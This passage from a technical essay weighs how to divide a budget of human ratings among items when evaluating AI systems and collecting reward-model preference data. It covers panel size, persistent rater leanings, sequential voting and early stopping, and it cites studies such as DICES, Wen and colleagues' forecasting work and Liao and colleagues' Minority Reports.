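| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 raters | 250 ratings, 240 raters |

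The two measures behave differently because large panels can hide a difference between how often people and a model give the same answer. Suppose 70 percent of people call a conversation unsafe, model A calls it unsafe in 70 percent of its answers, and model B in only 64 percent. With one human answer and one model answer, A matches the person 58 percent of the time and B 55.6 percent. With very large samples, the majority answer is "unsafe" for the people and for both models, so both models appear to match people perfectly.

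A measure that compares shares has the opposite problem. One vote can only give a share of 0 or 100 percent, so even model A seems to match people poorly. On Pandita and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the worst possible), A would score 0.84 on this conversation with one answer each and about 0.10 with a hundred each.

The large panels in the last column leave very few items. On DICES, 500 ratings cover about six conversations at 80 raters per conversation, and in the last row 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because B contains the same proportion of noise on every item. A real system may fail only on some topics, such as medical advice, and a test with six conversations could easily miss those topics. The best panel size also depended on the statistical criterion. On DICES, with the same budget and measure, seven raters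 per item gave the narrowest confidence interval.

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one, three or five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice suits tests of how well a system reflects a range of opinion. For majority answers, one or two raters work best on every dataset in the table except the one with twelve possible answers, and a preference vote usually has two possible answers.

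### Raters who judge every item

These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. But a strict rater is strict on many items, and having the same people judge more items does not average this out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real ratings. They compared drawing new raters for each DICES conversation with keeping one group for all conversations, which let each person's habits carry over.

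Keeping the group together raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100, measured by average error. The budget was 1,000 ratings in both cases, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. The true optimum may be higher, since 100 was the largest panel tested. Comparing majority answers instead gave a best number of 40, whether or not the group was kept together.

They repeated the test on the toxic comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20. For average error, accounting for the batches raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20 and doubled the required budget to 1,000 ratings. For majority answers, one rater per comment remained best, but the required budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

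A small extension of the earlier formula shows where the larger panels come from. Let R be the variance of raters' overall leanings. If the same K people judge all N items, the variance of an average is

A/N + R/K + B/(NK),

where B now covers only the variation that remains. Extra items do not reduce R/K. For a fixed number of votes T = NK, with free items, the best panel size is √(RT/A), which grows with the budget. With A at 0.04, R at 0.01 and 1,000 votes, it is about 16.

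This is an argument for more people, but not necessarily for more votes per item. In DICES, everyone rated everything, so adding a person also added a vote to every item. A developer who gives each comparison to a different person gets a thousand people from a thousand single votes. Preference datasets often have far fewer people than that. If 40 contractors share the work equally and R is 0.01, their leanings alone add a standard error of 1.6 percentage points to an estimate of what the wider population prefers. In the worked example, the error from having only 3,000 single votes was 0.9 points, so hiring more contractors would help more than collecting more votes from the same ones.

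### Predicting votes on new items

A reward model has to predict votes on comparisons that nobody has judged. Wen, Zhang and Tan studied a related task in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (October 2026). They used recorded conversations in which three people had labeled the emotion of each turn. Their program was given some of the votes on one turn and had to predict all three votes on the next.

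The study compared two ways of dividing a budget of votes among turns. One spread the votes as evenly as possible, and the other gave three votes to some turns and none to the rest. With an average of one vote per turn, for example, either every turn had one vote or a third of the turns had three. Across five budgets on each of three datasets, spreading the votes gave better predictions in all 15 settings, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

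In a separate experiment that helps to explain this, Wen and colleagues hid one person's vote on a turn and predicted it from the other votes on that turn. On IEMOCAP, one of the datasets, seeing one vote multiplied the probability given to the hidden vote by 1.79 on average, and seeing a second multiplied it by a further 1.25. On a logarithmic scale, the second vote was worth 32 to 38 percent as much as the first across the three datasets. When votes go to only a third of the turns, the developer pays for less valuable second and third votes while the other turns have none.

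The test favored spreading votes over more turns, partly because the program had to make a prediction for every turn, including those that followed a turn without votes. The test also used existing turns, so no new items had to be produced. The program used the votes when predicting, whereas a reward model uses votes only during training. The result therefore supports single votes in reward-model training only indirectly. None of these experiments compared reward models trained on single votes with reward models trained on the same total number of votes from panels.

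Wen and colleagues also trained a model to predict which turns would benefit most from another vote. Allocating votes by its predictions beat spreading them evenly at all five budgets on two datasets, but did worse on the third, where the available features were weak predictors of which turns needed votes.

A developer can also save votes by choosing which responses to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best method paired items whose comparison was hard to predict from the results so far, an idea borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar results. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better.

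The saving would probably be smaller for preference data. In the simulation, all 100 items were ranked on one scale and each was compared with dozens of others, whereas most prompts in a preference dataset have only a few responses. Pairing closely ranked items also produces comparisons on which raters disagree, and Gooding and Mansoor's reward model did worst when trained on low-agreement comparisons.

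### Settling one item

Spreading votes across more items works for averages and predictions because errors on different items partly cancel. If the developer needs the right verdict on one particular comparison, such as a disputed medical answer, it helps to collect more votes on that comparison rather than on unrelated items. Collecting them in sequence can reduce the number needed, because the developer can stop early if the verdict becomes clear.

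A panel of three can call the third rater only when the first two disagree. The verdicts match those of the full panel even if raters share errors. The average number of votes is 3 minus the agreement rate, or 2.42 at a competence of 0.7. It would have been 2.28 for OpenAI's 2020 raters, who agreed 72 percent of the time.

At a competence of 0.7, moving from one vote to the sequential panel adds an average of 1.42 votes per comparison and prevents 8.4 errors per hundred comparisons, or about one error for every 17 extra votes. At AlpacaFarm's rate of 30 cents per judgment, preventing an error costs about $5. That may well be worth paying for a medical verdict in a test set, but probably not for one of 100,000 training comparisons.

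Sequential voting also reduces the number of votes that larger panels need. A panel of five can stop once three raters agree, which takes 3.89 votes on average at the same competence and is right 83.7 percent of the time. Stopping once one response leads by two votes instead raises accuracy to 84.5 percent and lowers the average to 3.45 votes, but sets no fixed limit on the number of votes.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, tested a more elaborate way of stopping early. A professional labeling company had 94 people answer yes-or-no questions about objects in street photographs, such as whether an object was a human being. Each question received five to twelve answers, about a million in total. The researchers then simulated stopping early by replaying the answers and canceling some before the program saw them.

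Their program estimated the risk that a person would disagree with the eventual majority, based on that person's record and how ambiguous the image was. It canceled high-risk answers only if the question already had at least three votes with less than 20 percent dissent. With hourly updates, it cut 35 percent of the answers, saved about 92 hours of work and kept more than 99.9 percent of the majority verdicts. A more cautious setting cut 22 percent of the answers and saved about 58 hours.

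Most preference datasets have no such surplus. The program never canceled any of the first three votes, so it would save none on a panel of three. The photographs were also easy, with only about 4 percent of answers differing from the majority.

Canceling votes likely to differ from the majority makes raters look more united than they are, as does HelpSteer's practice of keeping the three closest judgments. Liao and colleagues measured success by agreement with the original majority, so the rule could score well while preserving the majority's mistakes. It would also tend to cancel the votes of a rater who notices fluently written falsehoods that others miss.

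Calling a third rater has a milder version of the same weakness, since disagreement is a poor guide to where another vote will help. In the dataset where raters have a competence of 0.9 on half of the comparisons and 0.5 on the other half, about three quarters of the third votes go to the hard half, where they do not improve accuracy. The number of votes needed to prevent an error more than doubles, from 17 to 37. For the hard comparisons, a developer might do better to pay one specialist who can tell the responses apart than to add more raters who can only guess.
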